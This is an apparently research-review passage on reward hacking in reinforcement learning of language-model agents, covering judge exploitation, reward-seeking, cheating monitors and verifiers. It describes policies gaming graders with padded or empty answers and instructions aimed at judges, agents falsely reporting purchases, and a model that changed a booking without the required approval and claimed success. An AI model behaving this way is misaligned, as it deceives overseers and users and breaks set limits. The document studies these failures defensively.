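Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before real quality suffers. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold measure because people could not supply enough labels. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

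The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{selection}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much real improvement each unit of distance brings, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the developer should stop:

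| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best distance $d$ | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at that distance | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the best | 7.4 times the best |

The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers chose the formula for selection using data for up to 1,000 attempts per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

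Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, though the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

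The curves also qualify the WebGPT result. Reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much more than selection does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than selection.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these policies' GPT-4-judged win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

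Most of this evidence comes from single written answers. Gao and colleagues mention similar-looking results on WebGPT's browsing task but did not fit curves to them. They warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. An agent's performance may not decline smoothly if it finds one reliable way to exploit the evaluator.

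### Two cases from agent training

A web agent that Yang and colleagues trained with the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge clearly exploited it, earning higher training rewards but performing worse than an agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge's size was not the problem, because their distilled judge also has eight billion parameters, and training with it produced curves close to those from GPT-4.1.

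Fine-tuning made the difference, but it gave the distilled judge two advantages that the experiment can't separate. The judge was trained to copy a stronger judge's verdicts, and its examples came from online training, so it had already seen the sort of behaviour that reinforcement learning produces. The experiment also compares only one training run per judge.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw a policy exploit a much stricter evaluator in *GAIA2*, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference list. A program checks exact details, such as which email is being answered, and a language model judges free text, such as a message's body.

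When the researchers used this verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it in search tasks. The only action that counts in these tasks is the final message with the answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the language model that judges the message. The policy filled its message with increasingly complicated code-like text that contained no answer, and the overloaded language model accepted it. The researchers added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

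On 450 human-labelled trajectories, the verifier had 99% precision and 95% recall, while a language model given the same criteria and judging everything at once had only 53% precision. These trajectories came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figures don't measure how accurately the verifier would judge a policy trained on its verdicts. The researchers also tested the verifier on correct action lists they had deliberately altered, but noted that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody has anticipated.

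### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can tell in advance which ones. Their explanation is simple: training can only reinforce a trick that the policy sometimes tries and the judge sometimes rewards. They call the product of these two rates a trick's exposure:

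$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's attempts that use the trick, and FPR is the share of such attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. The result is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

Suppose the kettle agent makes 240 attempts per step. In 2% of them it claims without evidence that the order went through, and the judge accepts 30% of these claims. In 0.1% it invents an order number, which the judge always accepts. The exposures, or expected numbers of accepted false claims per step, are 1.44 and 0.24, so the policy should first learn to make unsupported claims, even though the judge is better at catching them.

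Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as stray punctuation, bare assertions of correctness and instructions addressed to the judge. The original policy produced these in 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce them. The researchers therefore added each kind to the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of examples, and rotated the rates between runs. This let them change how often the policy produced a given kind of empty answer without changing how often the judge accepted it.

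The researchers ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges, and in 12 of these runs the policy began to exploit the judge. They did ten further runs to test predictions they had recorded before training. In four of them, a rule blocked one of the tricks. In the other six, the fine-tuning data contained only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

| Runs | Exposure named the first exploit | False-positive rate alone | Frequency alone |
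|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| One trick blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Not reported |
| Two tricks planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The researchers chose the last two sets of runs so that exposure and a simpler predictor would make different predictions, which lowers the simpler predictors' scores. Exposure still has a large advantage in the main runs, which are the fairer comparison.

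The judges' ordinary accuracy gave no useful warning of exploitation. If less accurate judges were exploited more, ranking the judges by accuracy should have separated exploited tricks from the rest with an AUC above 0.5, but the AUC was 0.379. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in only one.

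All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it solved five to seven times. The explanation lies in how GRPO normalises rewards. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight attempts in a group, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of attempts on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted trick on a hard problem was therefore often the only attempt in its group to earn a reward, which made its advantage about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

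The failed prediction shows that exposure is too simple a measure because it ignores the judge's average acceptance rate. After a rule blocked the leading trick, the trick with the highest exposure was one that the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's outputs, so this trick was rewarded hardly more than an average attempt, and the policy had little incentive to use it more. The policy came to exploit the trick ranked third by exposure instead. Counting only acceptance above the average handles such cases better, and it raised the AUC for predicting whether a trick would be exploited at all from 0.974 to 0.993.

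Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. The more frequent trick won first in four two-trick runs, but by step 300 the other trick had replaced it in three of them. Once most attempts use a successful trick, another can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. Blocking a trick gave little protection. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the original winner, another trick took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

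The audit takes only 4,000 samples from the starting policy, about 5% of the responses in one training run, plus a test of the judge on each trick. Its main weakness is that somebody has to list the tricks first. A shopping agent can mislead its judge in ways that no list contains, and a stronger policy may discover tricks that its starting version never tried.

### Siding with the grader

A policy might also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, rather than just a set of specific tricks. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another.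 They then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

Adding a style check should remove the advantage of a policy that has merely learned to send overloaded messages, but a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader could adapt to the new check, including in situations it wasn't trained on. The study covers a single training run and artificially taught beliefs, so it doesn't establish how often policies act on such beliefs or how strongly a learned evaluator encourages them to.

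### Penalties and early stopping

The most common safeguard is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. The penalty also allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

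Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their agent still improved on benchmarks not used in training. The penalty may not be necessary if the judge is good enough and the training run is limited. A penalty slows the exploitation of a bad judge, but it also slows learning.

Stopping early requires knowing when real success has peaked, and the training reward can't show this. Yang and colleagues tried updating the policy one, two or three times on each batch of attempts. The policy learned slowly with one update and did best with two. With three, the training reward stayed high while success on the benchmark peaked early and then declined.

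Early stopping requires gold measurements, which take a long time to collect. A person who spends five minutes on each of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web needs 25 hours to check one version of the agent. At a success rate of 67%, the standard error on 300 tasks is 2.7 percentage points, so a decline of three points between two versions could easily be chance. Checking many versions and keeping the best one also tends to overstate that version's success rate, because the highest score is partly luck.

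### Fresh labels

A developer can instead keep the evaluator up to date by labelling attempts from the current policy and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

A single reward model would give a gain of $\beta d$ at its best distance $d$, so using $k$ stages multiplies the gain by $1 + \log k$. Retraining the reward model once, halfway through, would raise the total gain by 69%, and retraining it three times would more than double the gain.

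This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that distances add up across stages and that every new reward model is as good for its policy as the first was for the starting policy. The second assumption requires plenty of labels at each stage. The formula must also fail for large $k$, since it would otherwise imply unlimited improvement. Fresh labels don't reduce the errors that $\alpha$ captures, such as random noise present from the start.

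The time or money needed to retrain an evaluator depends on who supplies the labels. If each stage needs as many labels as the distilled web judge, people would spend more than 1,000 hours labelling 12,500 attempts at five minutes each. Using GPT-4.1 would cost about $160, but the new evaluator would then inherit GPT-4.1's blind spots, however often the developer retrained it. Labelling only some of the attempts, as in the half-labelled RFPO run, takes less time or money. Thresholds and hybrid rewards need no new labels and limit how much reward a policy can gain from an evaluator's errors.

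### Training the critic with the policy

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a method that updates a critic after every batch. This is a critic in the loose sense, a model that reads an attempt and its score and writes advice. The agent makes one attempt at a task, the critic writes eight separate pieces of advice, and the agent tries again once with each. A separate scorer grades all the attempts. GRPO then trains the agent on the scores of its new attempts and the critic on how much its advice helped.

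If the first attempt scored $s_o$ and the new one scores $s_r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This is meant to reward the critic for finding the last small faults in good work. In practice, the first attempt's score cancels out, because all eight pieces of advice concern the same attempt and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Within each group, training therefore favors advice that brings the new attempt close to a perfect score.

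The researchers compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a version whose critic stayed frozen. These are the scores of an agent with four billion parameters:

| Task | GRPO | ECHO, critic frozen | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (research questions) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
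| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

With the frozen critic, the agent finished more than ten points behind GRPO on SciWorld, and a seven-billion-parameter agent finished nine points behind. The researchers attribute this to outdated advice from the critic. They also found that the reasons for the agent's failures changed during training.

However, the critic starts from the same base model as the agent. If the frozen critic stayed at that starting point throughout, the comparison is between a trained critic and an untrained one, and staleness is only one possible explanation for the result. The WebShop learning curves are somewhat better evidence for staleness, because the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later.

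The ECHO experiment provides little evidence about exploitation because the critic only gives advice, and the reward comes from a scorer that did not change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scorer is wrong, the critic may learn to exploit its quirks and lead the agent to do the same. Updating the critic and the agent together can keep the advice relevant, but the evaluator still needs outside information about real success. Han and colleagues' refitted critic had that information because it learned from fresh outcomes, and it kept the policy from collapsing. ECHO also takes a lot of compute, since every task requires nine attempts, eight critiques and updates to both models.

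### Verifiers that inspect the result

Most judges only read the record of an attempt, much of which the agent wrote itself. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones, and gave it access to the machine after the agent had finished. It works in four steps:

1. It looks around the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist.
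2. It uses the instruction and these findings to write a list of requirements.
3. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as taking a screenshot, opening a file or querying a database.
4. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict of success, failure or no decision.

The verifier's rules address the weakness that made earlier web judges easy to mislead. The verifier can use the agent's claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof. It reports success only if it finds lasting evidence, such as a saved file, for every essential requirement. It reports failure only if two separate checks contradict a requirement. Otherwise it abstains.

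The researchers compared the verifier with a judge that reads the record of the attempt and with a program that a language model writes for each task. All of them used the same version of Gemini. The first three columns of figures give the share of failed attempts that each accepted, according to the benchmarks' own checks:

| Benchmark | Judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Attempts that VeriCUA decided |
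|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Some of this improvement comes from caution, because the table counts abstentions as rejections. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 71% of real successes, fewer than the judge (75%) or the generated program (78%). On AndroidWorld it accepted more real successes than either, so caution can't explain the result there. Reading files and databases mostly helped it reach a decision. With access only to the screen on AndroidWorld, it abstained more often, but its false-positive rate stayed the same.

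Because only about a quarter of the ScienceBoard attempts succeeded, 23% of those that VeriCUA accepted were still failures.

Sun and colleagues used the verifier only to evaluate finished attempts, not to train a policy. A developer who used it for training would have to choose how to reward attempts on which the verifier abstains. A reward of 0 would teach the policy to avoid methods that leave little evidence, including sound ones. Dropping those attempts would lose 18% to 30% of the data and leave failures that the verifier can't establish unpenalized. The policy can also write to the machine that the verifier inspects, so it might learn to leave convincing files there.

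A verifier is also limited by what it can access. For the kettle task, it could open the order history page in the user's account, which is much better evidence than the agent's final message, but it could not query the shop's database.

### Spotting exploits in the record

A developer who can't prevent every exploit could have another model read the trajectories and flag suspicious ones. Published results vary widely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat, language-model judges detected cheating almost perfectly in clear-cut cases. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a language model given the task, the agent's transcript and the official result identified cheating with only 36% accuracy.

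The main reason is that the two studies differ in where the evidence of cheating can be found. In *EvilGenie*, an agent typically cheats by writing the expected test answers into its program or by editing the test file, which anyone who reads the code and commands can recognise. Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks because a verdict on them requires facts from outside the transcript, such as which files reached the scoring program and where the reward came from. A transcript can show an attempt to cheat without showing whether it affected the score. For example, some agents in their wider collection tried to exploit weaknesses that the scoring program did not have.

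The 36% should therefore not be read as the usual accuracy of such monitors. It is low even for hard cases. In the main test, 84 of the 144 runs were honest, so a monitor that never reported cheating would have been right 58% of the time. The researchers describe the transcript reader's judgements as unstable.

BenchShield adds recorders to the software that runs the benchmark, outside the agent's reach. Using these records, it correctly classified 96% of the runs it decided, or 84% of all 144 runs, since it left 18 undecided. It wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating and never certified a cheating run as clean. However, most of the cheating runs were replays of recorded exploits.

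The same difference applies to learned evaluators. If an agent pads its answer with meaningless text to confuse the judge, a second reader can notice this from the answer, provided it doesn't share the judge's weakness. If the agent reports an order that never went through because the payment page timed out, the transcript may look the same as that of a real purchase. In that case, no second reader, however capable, can tell from the transcript whether the order went through.

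When cheating occurs in a run also affects what a monitor should read. Zheng and colleagues had people examine 456 trajectories drawn from more than 31,000 public runs, and 314 contained cheating. The typical first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the typical first success came at 76%. A monitor that reads only the beginning or the final answer would miss much of what happened.

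Full checks of this kind are too expensive to run on every training attempt. BenchShield costs $5 to $10 per run when language models help interpret the evidence. Checking all 54,000 attempts in the web agent's training would cost at least $270,000, compared with $545 for the judge that supplied the rewards. A developer could afford full checks on a small sample. The part that only checks recorded events needs no language model and takes less than two minutes, so it could cover far more attempts.

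Some exploits are easier to prevent than to detect. Running the scoring program in a separate environment that the agent can't reach would have removed 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks in each of four categories, including access to hidden answers and tampering with trusted files. None of the isolation measures helped when the success criterion was too weak. A judge that accepts a false claim has this weakness, so running it on a separate machine would not stop it from accepting the claim.

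## Reported gains and what they show

Agents trained with this pipeline usually perform much better than the models they started from. The learned evaluator's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because fine-tuning accounts for part of the gain, another reward might have worked just as well, and a language model often scores the final test too.

WebRL (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early form of the pipeline for web agents. It improves a fine-tuned model on self-hosted websites, using a trained reward model to judge each finished attempt and a curriculum to supply new tasks as the agent learns. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) builds on WebRL with MiRA, a method that adds a reward for progress towards intermediate goals. In *OpAgent* (2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues at Ant Group trained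 web agents with WebJudge as the main source of reward.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a useful contrast because its reward doesn't come from a learned evaluator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) presents it as a test environment for business tasks, in which a program inspects the database after the agent has finished. Microsoft later used this check as a reward (*ThinkingBox*, 2026). PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports the average scores before and after that training.

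| System | Base model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL | Source of reward | Judge of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o, o4-mini |
| OpenWebRL-4B, distilled judge | Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.3% | 8B judge trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts | GPT-4o, o4-mini |
| OpenWebRL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o, o4-mini |
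| *SWE-RM*, hybrid | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 54.8% | Tests plus learned evaluator | Hidden tests |
| *SWE-RM*, tests alone | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | 51.8% | Tests | Hidden tests |
| WebRL | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 20.6% | 38.8% | Trained reward model | Benchmark's rules |
| WebRL | Gemma 3 12B | 6.4% | 30.9% | 35.1% | Trained reward model | Benchmark's rules |
| MiRA | Gemma 3 12B | 6.4% | 30.9% | 43.0% | WebRL's reward model plus progress estimates | Benchmark's rules |
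| OpAgent, 87 websites | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.01 of 5 | – | 3.56 of 5 | WebJudge plus step penalties | WebJudge |
| OpAgent, WebArena | Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.4% | Skipped | 38.1% | WebJudge plus step penalties | Benchmark's rules |
| ThinkingBox | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | Skipped | 60.8% | Database check | Database check |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The OpenWebRL scores are averages over WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop. The WebRL scores come from the comparison by Wang, Gooding and colleagues on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted websites. OpAgent's WebArena score is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but scores can be compared within a row or between rows that share a base model.

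### How much comes from imitation

For OpenWebRL-4B, fine-tuning added 12.7 points and reinforcement learning another 16.4, or 56% of the total gain. The 8B version's gains split about the same way. With MiRA, most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which raised Gemma 3 by 24.5 points, while reinforcement learning added 12.1. One likely reason is that a model that solves only 6% of tasks lacks basic skills, which demonstrations teach quickly.

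These figures don't show what either stage would achieve alone. Without fine-tuning, for example, reinforcement learning hardly improved the OpenWebRL agent on hard tasks.

Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score above that of its teacher, a model with 235 billion parameters. With the same limit of 30 steps, the teacher averaged 62.3% on the three benchmarks, six points less than the agent. Copying the teacher's successes would probably not have been enough to surpass it.

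Yang and colleagues also compared GRPO with continued imitation. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, a second agent made its own attempts on live websites, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that the judge accepted. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30%, while that of the GRPO agent rose above 50%. (These rates leave out tasks that ended because of a blocked page or a lost connection.)

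The size of the decline is surprising, because the first step of such imitation is a policy-gradient step without a baseline, which should produce slow improvement. The imitating agent trained on a fixed number of tasks per round, without the rule that discards tied groups. The experiment therefore favours GRPO in this setting but doesn't establish that filtered imitation has to fail.

The other papers give less evidence of how the gains divide between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the 87 websites, OpAgent's score rose from 2.01 to 3.09 with reinforcement learning alone and to 3.56 when fine-tuning came first. However, the fine-tuning data included high-scoring attempts from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, so the extra 0.47 isn't purely a gain from imitation. *SWE-RM* doesn't report how well its policy did before reinforcement learning, so its results can show which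 reward worked better but not how much the training added.

### What the evaluator adds over another reward

The clearest comparison is in *SWE-RM*, which trained the same coding policy with four different rewards. The hybrid reward beat tests alone by three points on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also tested all four policies on other benchmarks, with these success rates in percent:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
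|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus evaluator | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Evaluator alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated evaluator | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Adding the good evaluator to the tests gained 2.2 points on average, while using the bad evaluator instead of the tests lost 11 points. A developer who isn't sure of an evaluator's quality therefore risks losing far more than the evaluator is likely to add.

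The bad evaluator was poorly calibrated, but it also had only 5,000 training examples, all from one model's attempts at one collection of tasks. The good evaluator had about 100,000. The comparison shows how much a weak evaluator can hurt, but it doesn't establish that poor calibration was the cause.

The second row is the most encouraging result for tasks without tests. With the evaluator as the only reward, the policy did about as well on these benchmarks as with real test results. On SWE-bench Verified it improved faster at first but levelled off lower. However, the evaluator was trained on test results, so a developer without any tests would have to get the labels elsewhere. Its training data and the reinforcement learning tasks also came partly from the same two collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, so it may have been trained on test results for some of the tasks it later scored.

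MiRA adds something different, a reward for getting closer to the goal. It works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each task into subgoals. To copy a code repository, for instance, the agent has to click the "Clone" button and choose a connection type.
2. For successful attempts, a checker finds the step at which the agent reached each subgoal. Every step then gets a progress label between 0 and 1, rising in a straight line from one subgoal to the next.
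3. A network $P$ learns to predict this label from the history.
4. During reinforcement learning, each step earns a bonus for the predicted progress it made.

Suppose a task has three subgoals, and the agent reaches the second at step 4 and finishes at step 9. Progress rises from 0.67 to 1 over those five steps, so the label at step 7 is 0.87. With $r_t$ as the ordinary reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

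$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(h_{t+1}) - P(h_t)]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to $\alpha$ times the difference between the last estimate and the first, so the agent can't earn more by undoing and repeating the same progress.

A separate value function $V$ predicts final success. It starts, like the policy, from the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer. The advantage mixes a one-step error with the full return:

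$$A_t = \lambda\,[r'_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)] + (1-\lambda)\,[G_t - V(h_t)]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount and $G_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ on. A larger $\lambda$ gives the value function more weight, the reverse of its effect in GAE. MiRA then adjusts the policy until $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is close to $A_t$ for each recorded action, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy and $\beta$ limits how far the new policy moves from it. MiRA can therefore learn from old attempts as well as new ones.

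The subgoals are better for measuring an attempt's progress than for judging whether it succeeded. The share of subgoals completed predicted success with an AUC of 0.84, but 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal failed, and 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one. All the attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the subgoals may fit other agents less well.

MiRA and WebRL started from the same fine-tuned Gemma model and used the same reward model for finished attempts. MiRA solved 71 of the 165 tasks and WebRL 58. This is fairly direct evidence for the progress reward, although MiRA also had extra supervision from Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Gemini was not simply a better agent to learn from, since it solved only 23.0% of the tasks itself.)

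The WebRL baseline may be weak, though. Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained the Gemma version themselves and took the Llama version from WebRL's public release. The Llama model is smaller and scored lower after fine-tuning, but after WebRL it scored 38.8%, against 35.1% for Gemma. WebRL thus added about 18 points to Llama and 4 to Gemma, a much larger difference than MiRA's lead. The 18 is approximate because the fine-tuned Llama model's score on map tasks, 33.3%, is impossible with the 26 map tasks in this test and so probably comes from a slightly different version of the test.

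The remaining comparisons of evaluators are less informative. The two OpenWebRL-4B agents scored almost the same, but one agent's judge had been trained to copy the other's, so the two rewards are hardly independent. Guo and colleagues report no training run with WebJudge alone or the step penalties alone. RFPO's frozen critic did nearly as well as exact rewards on mathematics problems, but exact rewards brought little gain there.

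### When a judge also marks the test

OpAgent's test on 87 websites has the most obvious overlap between training reward and test score. WebJudge rates each training attempt for task completion, accuracy of actions and efficiency, and these ratings supply most of the reward. WebJudge also scores the test. The rise from 2.01 to 3.56 could therefore come from better work, from behavior that WebJudge overrates, or both. Testing on new websites doesn't settle this, because WebJudge would probably overrate the same behavior there.

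The averages also leave out attempts that WebJudge marked as blocked, for example by a login page. There were 12 of these for the base model, 17 after reinforcement learning alone and 10 after both stages. If each counted as one point, the averages would be 1.87, 2.68 and 3.27, so the exclusions don't explain the gain.

The WebArena experiment by Guo and colleagues is better evidence that WebJudge's rewards can produce real improvement, because the benchmark checks success independently of WebJudge. The success rate rose by 8.1 points with one attempt and by 10.7 with five. But the researchers trained the agent on the test's own instructions, though without the answers, so these gains are weak evidence of improvement on new tasks. Success on map tasks rose from 8.2% to 42.3%, while the other four sites gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points. The agent may have learned to get past one particular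 obstacle on the map site.

OpAgent's best-known result, 71.6% on WebArena, comes from a system of four modules. Gemini 3 Pro runs three of them, using tips that people wrote for each website. The fourth is a model that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, so the result is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

In OpenWebRL, the reward and test judges partly overlap. GPT-4.1 gave the rewards, while GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web. All three models come from OpenAI, so they probably share some errors. Several of the paper's other experiments, including the one on filtered imitation, used GPT-4.1 for both reward and test. GPT-4.1 also scored the training curves that showed the weakness of the untuned Qwen judge, which gave an advantage to the agent trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

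A judge's errors don't always exaggerate a gain. If the true success rate is $s$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of successes and $b$ of failures, the measured rate is

$$m = sa + (1-s)b$$

If a judge accepts a constant share $a$ of successes and $b$ of failures, the measured gain is $a - b$ times the true gain. On Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning raised the measured success rate from 47% to 67%. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of successes and 20% of failures. The true rates would then be 41.5% and 72.3%, a gain of 30.8 points instead of 20.

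The share of failures the judge accepts, $b$, could rise as the policy learns what the judge accepts. If the policy had not improved, $b$ would have to rise from 20% to 54% to produce the same result. That rise is large and seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a rate of 54% is possible, since WebVoyager's judge accepted 60% of another agent's failures on tasks from this benchmark. Human labels for a few hundred attempts from before and after training would show how much $b$ had changed.

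False acceptances matter even more when an agent gets several attempts, because one false acceptance is enough for the task to count as solved. They may therefore have inflated another result from Yang and colleagues, that OpenWebRL-4B solves over 90% of tasks at least once in four attempts.

The researchers also analysed 100 failed attempts. They attributed 51 to blocked pages and other technical problems, 27 to poor reasoning or missed constraints, 13 to misreading or misusing the page, and 9 to unclear tasks or errors by the judge. This suggests that better browser access could raise the score considerably without changing the policy. The analysis doesn't help estimate false acceptances, because those attempts counted as successes.

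### One training run and a few hundred tasks

A score on a few hundred tasks is uncertain even if every verdict is correct. The next table gives rough standard errors, calculated from the published scores and the number of tasks as if the two scores in each comparison were independent. Both agents attempt the same tasks, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error |
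|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL-4B: after RL vs after fine-tuning | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| OpenWebRL-4B: GPT-4.1 vs distilled judge | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| MiRA vs fine-tuned Gemma | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| MiRA vs WebRL on Gemma | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| *SWE-RM*: hybrid vs tests alone | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The OpenWebRL gain is far too large to be due to chance, and MiRA's gain over the fine-tuned model probably isn't due to chance either. The comparisons between rewards are much less certain.

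On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reward leads by 15 tasks out of 500. Each policy attempted each task once, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks had different outcomes under the two policies. The lead would reach two standard errors only if the outcomes differed on 56 tasks or fewer. That would be unusually close agreement, since even repeated runs of the same model can differ by several percentage points on this benchmark. Ten attempts per task would have reduced the standard error to one percentage point or less.

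The hybrid reward also led on the other four benchmarks, which makes pure luck in testing less likely, but the leads are small. The Terminal-Bench scores are consistent with a test of 80 tasks, in which case the lead there would be two tasks.

The near-tie between OpenWebRL's two judges is also weak evidence that they are equally good. The agent trained with the distilled judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, and these differences nearly cancel in the average. With a standard error of 2.4 points, either judge could be four points better, though the distilled judge is clearly a usable substitute.

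None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. A second run with another random seed could produce a better or worse policy, and testing the first policy on more tasks wouldn't reveal this. *SWE-RM* reports no repeated reinforcement learning runs or error bars. Its four extra benchmarks were used to test the same trained policies, so they don't count as repetitions of the training. The headline results of the other systems also appear to come from one run each.

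### A database check as the reward

A program that inspects the result avoids some of these problems. In one ThinkingBox task, a traveller wants to exchange a hotel suite for a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking anyway, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 steps of GRPO, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

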